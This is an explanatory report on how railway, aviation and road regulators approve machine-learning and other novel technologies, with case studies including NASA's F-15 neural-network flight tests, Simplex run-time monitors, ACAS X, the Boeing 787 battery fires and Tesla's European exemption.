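European law gives railways a way to justify a system that no standard covers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, sets out how to assess the risks of a change to a railway. Whoever proposes the change, usually a railway or a manufacturer, first decides whether it is significant. If the change affects safety, the decision depends on factors such as how novel and complex it is and what could credibly happen if it failed. An ML system that detected obstacles for a driverless train would almost certainly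 count as significant.

The proposer can then show that a risk is acceptable in three ways. It can follow a recognised code of practice, such as a standard. It can compare the new system with a similar one that has proved safe in use under similar conditions. For hazards that neither method covers, it must estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers, in words or both. An independent body assesses the work but may not dictate which method the proposer uses. A proposer that departs from a code of practice must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

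The regulation also sets failure-rate limits for electronic systems. If a function's failure could lead directly to an accident that would typically affect many people and cause multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the function fails no more than once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one.

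A proposer that relies on the numbers must also control systematic faults through processes defined in "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". For railway software, the natural choice is EN 50716, so an assessor could raise its table again. The regulation lets a proposer argue for an ML system on its merits, but the proposer must still take the standards into account.

Deutsche Bahn has tried this approach. Its ARGO project is developing a robot that drives underneath high-speed trains and photographs them, so that software can look for cracks, tears and other damage. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes how the company considered each of the three methods. EN 50716 was suitable for the conventional software, although strictly speaking the robot is neither a signalling system nor part of a train. A research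 institute looked for a code of practice for the ML part and found nothing comprehensive enough in the railway, car, aviation or medical industries. Walter and Hegemann also knew of no comparable system that had replaced human inspectors, since the existing ones only assist them, so the remaining method was explicit risk estimation.

Deutsche Bahn plans to have the robot and human inspectors check the same trains for a time and compare their results. It is not obvious how to score the comparison if, for example, the robot misses a torn cable but finds a cracked bracket that the inspector missed. One possible rule is to let such errors cancel out only when both parts have the same safety integrity level (SIL), but Walter and Hegemann leave this to future research. They also found that nobody knows very precisely how often human inspectors miss defects.

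Real damage is rare, so the developers have to create artificial images of it. Walter and Hegemann recommend using different techniques to generate the training and test images, because a network might otherwise learn to recognise the technique and do misleadingly well on the test. Testing every combination of conditions, such as lighting and dirt, is also a problem, because ten conditions with four possible values each can combine in more than a million ways. Walter and Hegemann suggest choosing tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which would take only a few dozen tests here. They cite case studies in which many failures came from a single condition or a combination of two. These tests could still miss a failure that needed three conditions at once.

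### The French authority's conditions

In October 2023, the French rail safety authority, EPSF, published its position in *Artificial intelligence*, a non-binding discussion note. EPSF admits in the note that it has no expertise in machine learning (ML), but it handles safety authorisations in France, so a supplier has good reason to read the note. French national rules contained no requirements for ML at the time.

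EPSF set three conditions for a subsystem that contains a trained model.

- It must be certifiable. The developer has to establish how accurate each output is within stated limits of use, such as speed, light and weather, and monitor whether it stays that accurate.
- It must be reproducible. After an accident, investigators have to be able to run the same version on the same inputs. EPSF takes this to mean that the model must be frozen before it enters service and that a device like a flight recorder must store its inputs.
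- It must be auditable. Investigators, and any staff who rely on the model in their work, need the skills and tools to judge why it gave a particular answer.

EPSF authorises whole vehicles or whole fixed installations, not separate ML components, so the accuracy a model needs depends on what the train does with its output. In one of EPSF's examples, a camera system reports a person, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or a clear track. The train brakes hard for any of the first four, so confusing a person with a tree makes no difference. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because stopping beside a fire could be dangerous. If the system mistook a person for smoke, the train would speed up towards them. The safety argument therefore depends much more on how reliably the system recognises smoke and a clear track than on its overall score.

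The authority uses the targets in Regulation 402/2013, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and notes that the regulation allows a less strict target if the country's existing level of safety can be maintained. It does not say how many tests a developer would need, and the number could vary greatly between functions. If a driverless train meets one red signal an hour and misreading it could cause a collision with many deaths, the 10⁻⁹ target allows one mistake in a billion red signals. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three billion successful tests. If the train meets a person on the track once in 10,000 hours and the assessor counts only those occasions, the 10⁻⁷ target allows the system to miss one person in 1,000. About 3,000 successful tests would then be enough, provided they were representative of real conditions.

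Boucault and colleagues, all of EPSF, assume that developers will have to use statistical evidence of this kind. They find it "difficult to envisage" a formal proof that an ML subsystem is accurate. This is a considerable change for France, where the Paris operator RATP had made formal proof central to its driverless line 14. An engineer can prove that a program never admits two trains to the same section of track because both the program and the rule are exact, but there is no exact rule for what a person looks like.

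When a model only advises a person, EPSF would expect that person to be able to question its answers and check them by other means. This works for false alarms but not for missed defects. If software that inspects rails misses a crack, it reports nothing for the maintenance worker to question.

### Approvals so far

It is unclear whether any railway has put an ML function into service at SIL 2 or above. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application, on railways or elsewhere. The project that Walter and Hegemann described in December 2024 was still under development, and its detailed safety argument was unpublished. Authorities such as EPSF approve whole trains and installations, so an approval could include an ML component without highlighting it.

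## Learned behaviour kept behind a monitor or a lookup table, 1999 to 2026

A developer can avoid certifying a learned component to the highest level if the system's safety doesn't depend on it. A neural network can control the machine while a simpler, conventionally developed program monitors it and takes over when something goes wrong. NASA experimented with this arrangement on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Alternatively, engineers can do all the computation beforehand and install only a table of the answers.

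### Neural networks on the F-15

Flight control software needs figures for how strongly an aircraft responds to inputs such as a movement of its tail, and these vary with speed and attitude. Engineers normally store the figures in tables. In flight tests that finished in April 1999, a neural network supplied them instead. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) describes how NASA and Boeing first ran the network without connecting it to the controls. They then let it feed a research controller, which the pilot could quickly switch off to return to the conventional one.

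This network was frozen and worked like a compressed table. Its developers had trained it on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft now had round ones. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that this mistake made the aircraft handle worse in pitch and that the team found it only after the flights. When the project restarted in 2001, NASA left the error in to see whether a second network, which learned during flight, could correct it. In 2003 the aircraft recorded the second network's corrections without using them. One pitch figure changed by more than 50%, and simulations suggested that the corrections would have improved the handling.

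In 2006 NASA let a learning network adjust the controls of an NF-15B aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports tests in which the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces, froze on command. Pulling the stick back then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst and ratings below 4 are in the top band.

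| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at its neutral position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network generally improved the pitch response, but with pilot B it tended to cause roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fell out of step. The developers had set the network to ignore small errors so that it wouldn't constantly adapt. The roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillations, so the one parameter that could have stopped them hardly changed. A lower threshold might have fixed this but made the network too sensitive elsewhere. The pilots also learned to fly with the frozen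 tail on their own, which left the network less to improve.

### Why no certified product followed

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, wrote that the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight control system, one that learns or re-estimates its own settings in flight. DO-178B had no special requirements for such software, so the barrier was a lack of accepted evidence. A developer had to specify the controller's performance and write tests for it, but the standard gave no measure of whether tests of a learning controller were adequate. The FAA and its designated engineers had to judge that without an earlier approval for comparison. Some developers insisted that ordinary methods could satisfy every guideline. Jacklin agreed that developers could produce the documents, but thought nobody could tell whether the documents proved enough.

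Manufacturers also had an accepted alternative in gain scheduling. Engineers work out and test controller settings for a grid of speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, then store them all. The flight computer selects the right set as conditions change. This works for almost any condition the designers can list in advance, but not for damage, because an aircraft can be damaged in too many ways to list.

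Ten years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) reported that no adaptive flight control software was yet known to be certified for commercial airspace. One of the biggest obstacles was that the standard mathematics can show an adaptive controller is stable, but not how close it is to becoming unstable.

The F-15's safety arrangements would also have been hard to transfer to an airliner. NASA used the network only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, with a test pilot on board. If the network caused problems, the aircraft reverted to its conventional controller. An airliner would need the same protection close to the ground. Reverting to the conventional controller also would not save an aircraft so badly damaged that only an adaptive one could fly it.

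### The run-time monitor

The general form of NASA's arrangement is called Simplex. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to 1998 work by Seto and others, and quote Sha's 2001 summary of the idea, "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards organisation ASTM published a version for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*.

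1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft.
2. A run-time monitor continuously compares the aircraft's behaviour, the controller's commands or both with a trigger threshold. An "input manager" checks the data first, so that a faulty sensor is less likely to mislead the monitor.
3. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor tells a switch to disconnect the complex controller and connect a simple backup.
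4. The backup keeps the aircraft safe and, if possible, brings it back inside the threshold, after which the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

The threshold lies some way inside a set of outer limits. If the aircraft crosses those, the whole arrangement has failed.

The complex controller can be used without any of the evidence that DO-178C requires, but the monitor, switch and backup still need that evidence. If the job is critical enough to need level A software, all three must be level A, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain. The developer must also establish the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the backup can deal with it. The aircraft may not use the arrangement outside those conditions. The developer can then use cheap commercial parts or a neural network, and can improve the network later with much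 less recertification. Medical device companies needed an act of Congress to get a similar allowance for later improvements.

Adding a monitor and backup can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose a dangerous failure is acceptable once in a billion hours, and the network misbehaves once in 1,000 hours. The monitor and backup can then fail once in every million times they are needed. By the formula for failure-free testing, about 3,000 hours of flying would support the network's figure with 95% confidence, and three million simulated emergencies would support the figure for the monitor and backup. Testing the network alone to the same standard would take three billion hours. The calculation assumes that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and that whatever upsets the network doesn't also upset the monitor. A blocked airspeed sensor could easily upset both.

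One such arrangement is already in use on US Air Force F-16s, with the pilot as the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness, an automatic system takes over, pulls up and then hands control back. Avoiding the ground suits this design well because a computer can calculate whether a crash is imminent without knowing the pilot's intentions.

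ASTM's document is voluntary. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such controllers, and it could only anticipate that authorities would accept the method.

### Reaction time and false alarms

NASA's tests showed that a monitor can act too late or not at all. The team worried most about a "hardover", a command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a test in which the first monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit, though the team still considered that acceleration unacceptable.

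The team solved this by monitoring the network's commands as well as the aircraft's motion. A "floating limiter" let commands change quickly within a narrow window, which could move only slowly. A command that kept changing in one direction soon reached the edge of the window, where the limiter held it back. If the command was still at the edge a tenth of a second later (in pitch), the limiter disconnected the network. The peak load fell to about 2.3 g.

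A simpler example shows how much warning a monitor needs. Suppose a drone must never go below 30 metres, and a faulty network can make it descend at up to 10 metres per second. Sensing the problem, deciding and switching take half a second in total, and the backup can then slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second. If v is the speed of descent, t the delay and a the deceleration, the drone loses

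v × t + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

before it levels off, two and a half seconds after the threshold. The monitor must therefore act at 45 metres. If the drone can descend at 20 metres per second, it loses 50 metres and the monitor must act at 80. A drone that has to inspect roofs from 40 metres could not use the network at all in either case.

Now suppose the monitor checks the height ten times a second and one check in 10,000 wrongly shows the drone too low. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 3.6 false alarms. If the backup flies for five minutes after each one, it is in control for 18 minutes of every hour, or 30% of the time. A network that would have cut battery use by 10% now cuts it by 7%.

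The designer can require three bad readings in a row. If the errors are independent, false alarms then fall to about one in 28 million hours. The extra two readings take 0.2 seconds, so the threshold has to rise by another 2 metres. But a sensor fault that lasts a second produces ten bad readings in a row, so the real improvement would probably be much smaller.

ASTM tells designers to aim for an acceptable rate of false alarms but lets them choose the rate. In a few simulated cases for the F-15, Larson and colleagues found the floating limiter "too efficient", as it disconnected the neural network almost as soon as the network was engaged. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* reports that the only safety disconnections followed very aggressive movements by the pilots, so the monitor seems to have been reacting mostly to the pilots in these flights.

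### Checking a claim that the track is clear

In January 2026, the French company CLEARSY published *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, which describes a study it carried out for the International Union of Railways (UIC). In the study, a neural network examines camera images and proposes that the track ahead is free, one of the tasks that railways most want ML to do. The monitor is a separate safety controller that checks the proposal against rules about the geometry of the path, including the distance between the rails, whether they are parallel and how sharply they curve. The prototype uses a U-Net, a type of network that labels each part of an image.

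The network therefore has to produce something a conventional program can check. On most lines the rails are 1,435 mm apart. If the network reported 200 metres of clear track but placed the rails 1,600 mm apart at one point, the controller would reject the report. A person or a fallen tree would presumably also hide part of a rail and leave a gap in the path. Rejecting a correct report only delays the train, as with the old signalling relays, because the train can usually stop.

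CLEARSY concludes that safety "relies solely on the controller", so nobody needs to justify how the network works. Henon (2025) suggests in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, UIC's presentation of the work, that this could make the highest safety levels achievable. It might also avoid the restriction on AI in EN 50716's table. If safety depends only on the controller, a supplier could argue that the network only needs Basic Integrity, where the table doesn't discourage AI.

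That argument depends on how much the controller checks. A network might draw two perfect rails straight through a person standing on the track, because it has learned what rails usually look like. A controller that examined only the shape of the rails would accept them, so it also needs some way to check them against the image. Even that check might miss a child sitting between the rails, who might hide neither of them. CLEARSY calls its prototype reliable but gives no error rates in its announcement. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) says the approach was inspired by work at MIT and that UIC would soon publish a recommendation on it.

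### ACAS X: behaviour computed in advance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of an imminent collision and advise them how to avoid it. Programmers wrote the rules of its predecessor, TCAS, largely by hand. For ACAS X, engineers had a computer find the best rules from a mathematical model of the problem. They listed the possible situations, estimated how each might develop after each possible piece of advice, and set a large penalty for collisions and a small one for unnecessary alerts. An algorithm called dynamic programming then worked backwards from the end of each encounter to calculate the expected penalty for every piece of advice in every situation.

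The aircraft carries only the resulting table. Its software finds the entries closest to the current situation, interpolates between them and gives the advice with the lowest penalty. As with a trained network, no programmer decided what the system should do in any particular encounter.

Even so, a table fits the older standards well. It never changes in flight, uses a known amount of memory, and can be read in a predictable time. The program that reads it is short enough to develop under DO-178C in the usual way, and the optimisation, which would be much harder to certify, is done on the ground. Engineers can inspect any entry and run the finished table through millions of simulated encounters. They still cannot trace an entry to a written requirement, but regulators were already used to stored numbers computed on the ground from gain scheduling. RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for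 the airliner version in 2018.

The drawback is the table's size. In ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, the advice depends on six quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, both aircraft's speeds, and the time until they are at the same height. With 20 values for each, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, situations. Storing a four-byte score for each of five pieces of advice in every situation would take about 1.3 GB, and doubling the number of values for every quantity would multiply that by 64. The real table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics.

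Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. In their simulations the network did slightly better than the table. This is an unusually favourable case for machine learning because the table is a complete specification, so engineers can check the network against every entry. That check doesn't cover the points between entries, where a network could in principle behave oddly.

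Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) addressed those points in *Reluplex*, named after their verification program. They studied a version that divided the job among 45 networks, each with 300 units that either pass on a number or output zero. The units in one network can be in 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two states, too many to check separately, so the program checks both states of a unit only when necessary. It proved that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input that made one network break another expected rule, and some of its checks ran out of time.

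These proofs cover every possible input in a region, which no amount of testing could do. But each proof is about only one rule, which someone has to think of first. The networks were also tiny compared with those used for image recognition.

Compressing the table into a network also brings back the evidence barrier that the table avoided. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, worked on an open-source system of this type, in which a network would replace the table to save memory. European regulators consider the existing software standards insufficient for ML and were still developing guidance, so Werner had to devise a method for one early step, defining the conditions in which the network must work. The method met most of the requirements Werner considered. A manufacturer with enough memory for the table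 would have little reason to take on this extra work.

### Where no simple check exists

A monitor is useful only if recognising a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. That is the case for height, g-forces and the distance between rails, but often not for perception. A program that could reliably check whether a network had missed a pedestrian would be a reliable pedestrian detector, and the designers could use it instead of the network. The German railway project safe.trAIn (2025) assumes that, for now, only ML can detect obstacles in open surroundings. If that is right, nobody can currently build a conventional monitor for the whole task. AVSI, an aerospace research group, lists as an open question whether Simplex can work for every ML application. Nguyen considers knowing what to monitor one of the main difficulties even in flight control.

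CLEARSY's answer to this problem is to reformulate the question so that part of it can be checked. Researchers at HTW Berlin instead compared several different networks for track detection in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025). That should catch some individual mistakes, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program is a reason not to assume that the networks will fail independently, especially as they may well have learned from similar photographs.

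A third approach is to limit the consequences of the network's errors instead of judging its output. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that flies over thinly populated land. If the drone leaves its permitted area, a monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a town. This works whatever error the network makes, but it would be useless for a drone that delivers parcels in a city.

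Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the strongest claim for monitors, that the architecture keeps any surprises left in a learned component from affecting safety. This is true only within the system's coverage, and only if changing controllers is itself safe. Suppose each takeover has a one in a million chance of causing a crash, perhaps because the backup starts from an awkward position. At the drone's rate of 3.6 false alarms an hour, false alarms alone would cause 3.6 crashes per million hours, which is 3,600 times the airliner limit. To meet the limit, the monitor could intervene only once in 1,000 hours.

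ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control passes to the backup, and to detect failures in the monitor and the switching mechanism. It also advises against using a monitor to make up for a poorly designed controller. A bad network would force the backup to take over constantly, and each takeover carries some risk.

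## Special conditions and exemptions for single products, 2007 to 2026

A run-time monitor can keep an unproven component from endangering a machine, but it doesn't help when the new feature is the battery itself or the lack of a steering wheel. In such cases an authority can write extra rules for one product, which aviation authorities call special conditions. It can also grant an exemption, which lets a named product or operator depart from a rule that still applies to everyone else.

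### How the FAA writes a special condition

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new type of aircraft in the United States applies to the FAA for a type certificate. If the design has a novel or unusual feature that existing safety standards don't adequately cover, section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Special conditions*, requires the FAA to write a standard that does. The new standard must provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing regulations. It is as binding as any other regulation, but applies only to that design and to later models on the same certificate that share the feature. The European agency, EASA, has a similar procedure, and its special condition SC-AI-01 concerns machine learning.

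The FAA normally publishes draft special conditions for comment, but it may not get many responses. When it proposed conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries in April 2007, only a pilots' union responded. The FAA's proposal on flying the 787 without normal electrical power drew no comments, according to *Special Conditions*. Few outsiders know enough about an unfinished aircraft to criticise its rules usefully, and those rules don't bind rival manufacturers.

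Special conditions can later become general rules, but section 21.16 sets no deadline for this. The FAA wrote its general rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after fires and failures had become more common. For lithium batteries, it has mostly repeated its special conditions without turning them into a general rule. It issued them for the Airbus A380 in 2006, the Boeing 787 in 2007 and non-rechargeable batteries on the 787-9 in 2017. It also issued them for non-rechargeable batteries that Honeywell wanted to install in Boeing 757s, according to the Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions*. The FAA's *Special conditions* (2022) contains battery requirements with the amendment number left blank, apparently so that staff can reuse the wording.

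### The conditions for the 787's batteries

Boeing wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787 for purposes including main battery power, emergency lighting and starting the auxiliary power unit (APU, a small engine in the tail). In its *Special Conditions* (2007), the FAA acknowledged that commercial aviation had little experience with them. Users in other industries, from mobile phones to electric cars, had reported safety problems. Overcharging can deposit metallic lithium inside a cell, and the lithium can ignite. The cell may then go into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. Some lithium-ion cells also contain a flammable liquid.

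The FAA wrote nine conditions. Several limited the damage a failure could do. For example, toxic gas must not build up in hazardous quantities, and the heat from a short circuit in a single cell must not endanger the structure or essential systems. Others required equipment or procedures, such as automatic control of charging, a way to disconnect a failing battery, a warning to the crew when the charge in a battery they depended on was too low, and regular measurements of capacity. Condition 2, the most demanding, required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which describes thermal runaway.

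The Air Line Pilots Association supported the proposal on condition that the FAA addressed its concerns. It enclosed a 2006 FAA report that found a fairly small fire could heat a lithium-ion cell until it sprayed flammable liquid. The union wanted crews to have a way to put out a battery fire, and later stressed that preventing one mattered more than reacting to it. The FAA replied that its requirements were intended to prevent such fires, and it issued all nine conditions as proposed.

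### January 2013

On 7 January 2013, the APU battery of a Japan Airlines 787 caught fire at a gate in Boston, after the passengers had left. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA grounded U.S.-registered 787s that day, and other authorities followed. The aircraft stayed grounded for about three months.

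Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent, meaning that it would release hot gas or liquid, less than once in ten million flight hours. The entire fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the second battery failed. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in 100,000 hours is 0.01, and the probability of two or more is about

0.01²/2 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. It was much more likely that the prediction was wrong.

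The FAA let the 787 fly again once airlines had installed a redesigned battery system. The order required enclosures around the main and APU batteries, new ducts, and replacement batteries and chargers. Boeing added insulation between the cells to stop a failure from spreading and designed the enclosure to vent smoke outside the aircraft. In January 2014, only one of the eight cells in a redesigned battery vented on a parked Japan Airlines 787.

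The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in its 2014 report on the Boston fire that a short circuit inside one cell had started a thermal runaway that spread to neighbouring cells. The NTSB could not establish what caused the short circuit, but it found that the cell manufacturer's process could leave defects capable of causing one.

The NTSB was more definite about the safety assessment. Boeing had assumed that an internal short circuit would only make the affected cell vent, without causing a fire or spreading to other cells. Boeing relied partly on a development test in which the battery's manufacturer drove a nail into a cell to short-circuit it, and the failure stayed in that cell. But the test didn't reproduce the battery's installation in the aircraft or the conditions likely to produce the worst result. The NTSB blamed Boeing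 for not designing against the most severe effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. The NTSB recommended a test that forces one cell of an installed battery into thermal runaway, and panels of independent experts to advise on new technology early in certification.

### Were the special conditions at fault?

Most of the fault seems to lie in how Boeing and the FAA showed compliance. Condition 2 prohibited any thermal runaway, so a battery that met the conditions could not have burned as the one in Boston did. Stricter wording would not have helped much if the FAA had accepted the same nail test as evidence.

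But the conditions had weaknesses. The FAA's introduction discusses overcharging, over-discharging and flammable liquids, but not manufacturing defects. Also, no test could prove that a design met Condition 2. If 300 batteries survive deliberate abuse, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 would fail under the same abuse, but can't conclude that failure is precluded. The developer therefore has to rely on assumptions about how cells fail, and one of Boeing's assumptions was wrong.

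A requirement to assume that one cell had failed and show that the battery contained the damage would have been easier to test. The NTSB also found it hard to trace each special condition through the assumptions in the safety assessment to the proposed test, and thought this was probably one reason the FAA missed the need for a thermal runaway test. The manufacturer and the authority had to work out for the first time which test belonged to each special condition, without the years of practice they would have had with a conventional feature.

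### Article 39 in Europe

Before a manufacturer can sell a type of car or component in the EU, a national authority must approve it. Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 lets a manufacturer seek approval for technology that is "incompatible with one or more regulatory acts" (*Chapter VII New Technologies or New Concepts*). The application must explain the conflict and show that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require.

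The national authority can first grant a provisional approval for its own country, and other countries may choose to recognise it. The European Commission needs the support of a committee of member states to extend the approval to the whole EU. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approvals lapse after six months.

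Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules as soon as it authorises an exemption, as the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, explains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. The FAA has no such duty under section 21.16. Article 40 should reduce unequal treatment, because competitors eventually get a rule they can all use, but evidence about one company's product can then shape the rule for everybody.

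### Tesla's supervised driving system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, brakes and changes lanes in towns and on motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and are still legally responsible. The system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, so Tesla needed an Article 39 exemption for the parts that conflicted with it. According to RDW, Ford had already obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways.

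Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's test programme covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 track scenarios. RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, it described over 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing. It also compared data from European test vehicles using the system with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

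This investigation was substantial, but outsiders can check little of it. RDW says it cannot always publish details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the test drivers were typical. If they were more attentive than ordinary owners, the comparison would make the system look safer than it is in everyday use.

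Independent researchers told Reuters that safety statistics Tesla had published and given to RDW amounted to misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and pointed to its own tests. But it softened its public claim about the system from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in its original statement to "at least as safe as" in June.

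RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define "relevant". Suppose ordinary driving causes one death every 200 million kilometres. A system five times as dangerous would cause one every 40 million, and would still have a chance of e^(−24/40), or about 55%, of covering 24 million kilometres without a death. The Dutch figures are therefore evidence against frequent, serious faults, but provide very little information about the risk of death.

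Other governments objected to the product as well as the evidence. Drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed the ability to speed, according to Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software*. France raised concerns about speed and how well the car monitored its driver. In October, Germany's transport ministry backed EU approval with a 10% limit on speeding, according to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

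Tesla accepted the 10% limit, tightened driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. The speed setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. By early December, 12 countries had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. The Commission was preparing a decision but wanted further changes.

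The committee had already met twice without voting. Its next meeting is on 15 December 2026, and France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population and could have blocked the approval with a few allies, which gave them a good deal of influence over the design. The lower speed limit is probably an improvement, but governments arrived at 10% by negotiation. Germany argued that slightly exceeding the limit can help traffic flow, which does not obviously show equivalent safety.

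### Part 555 in the United States

American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly intervenes afterwards. Many federal safety standards are written for cars with a driver, and some require mirrors or other equipment that a driverless vehicle doesn't need, though none forbids a computer from driving. A company that leaves out this equipment may need a temporary exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations.

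An exemption lasts two or three years, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. The manufacturer must apply on one of four grounds. It can claim economic hardship if it produces no more than 10,000 vehicles a year. The other grounds are a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, and overall safety equal to that of a compliant vehicle. OpenJurist's *49 USC 30113* limits exemptions on these three grounds to 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months.

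Few vehicles without manual controls have received exemptions. General Motors applied in 2018 for a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and withdrew the application in 2020 before receiving a decision. It applied again in 2022 for the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi, but abandoned the vehicle in 2024. Nuro received an exemption in 2020 for a small, slow delivery vehicle that carried no people. NHTSA granted it on the low-emission ground, because the vehicle was electric, and waived the requirements for mirrors and a windscreen, along with part of the rear-view camera standard. In 2025, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox received permission to demonstrate its robotaxi, but through a different exemption programme.

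NHTSA has tried to speed up the exemption process. In 2018 it changed its rules so that it could publish applications for comment sooner, and in 2026 it issued the interim guidance to help companies apply. It has also changed some of the general standards. Since 2022, vehicles without a steering wheel have been able to meet the main crash-protection standards without an exemption.

The cap limits both the harm exempt vehicles can do and how much anyone can learn from them. Suppose a company sells 2,500 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 125 million miles in total. To show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, they would need to drive 300 million miles without a death. That would take 2.4 years of a three-year exemption, even if the whole fleet were on the road from the first day. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the company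 could learn about injury rates sooner.

### Who has to ask, and who gets to learn

A product needs an exemption when it conflicts with existing rules, which is a poor guide to how risky it is. Waymo could put driverless taxis on American roads without a Part 555 exemption because it adapted ordinary cars that still had steering wheels. General Motors waited two years for an answer about a car without a steering wheel. In both cases the hardest safety question was whether the software could drive well enough, but the exemption process mainly covered the missing equipment. Tesla likewise needed an Article 39 exemption in Europe for a type of system that it could sell in America without prior approval, although RDW says the two software versions are not comparable.

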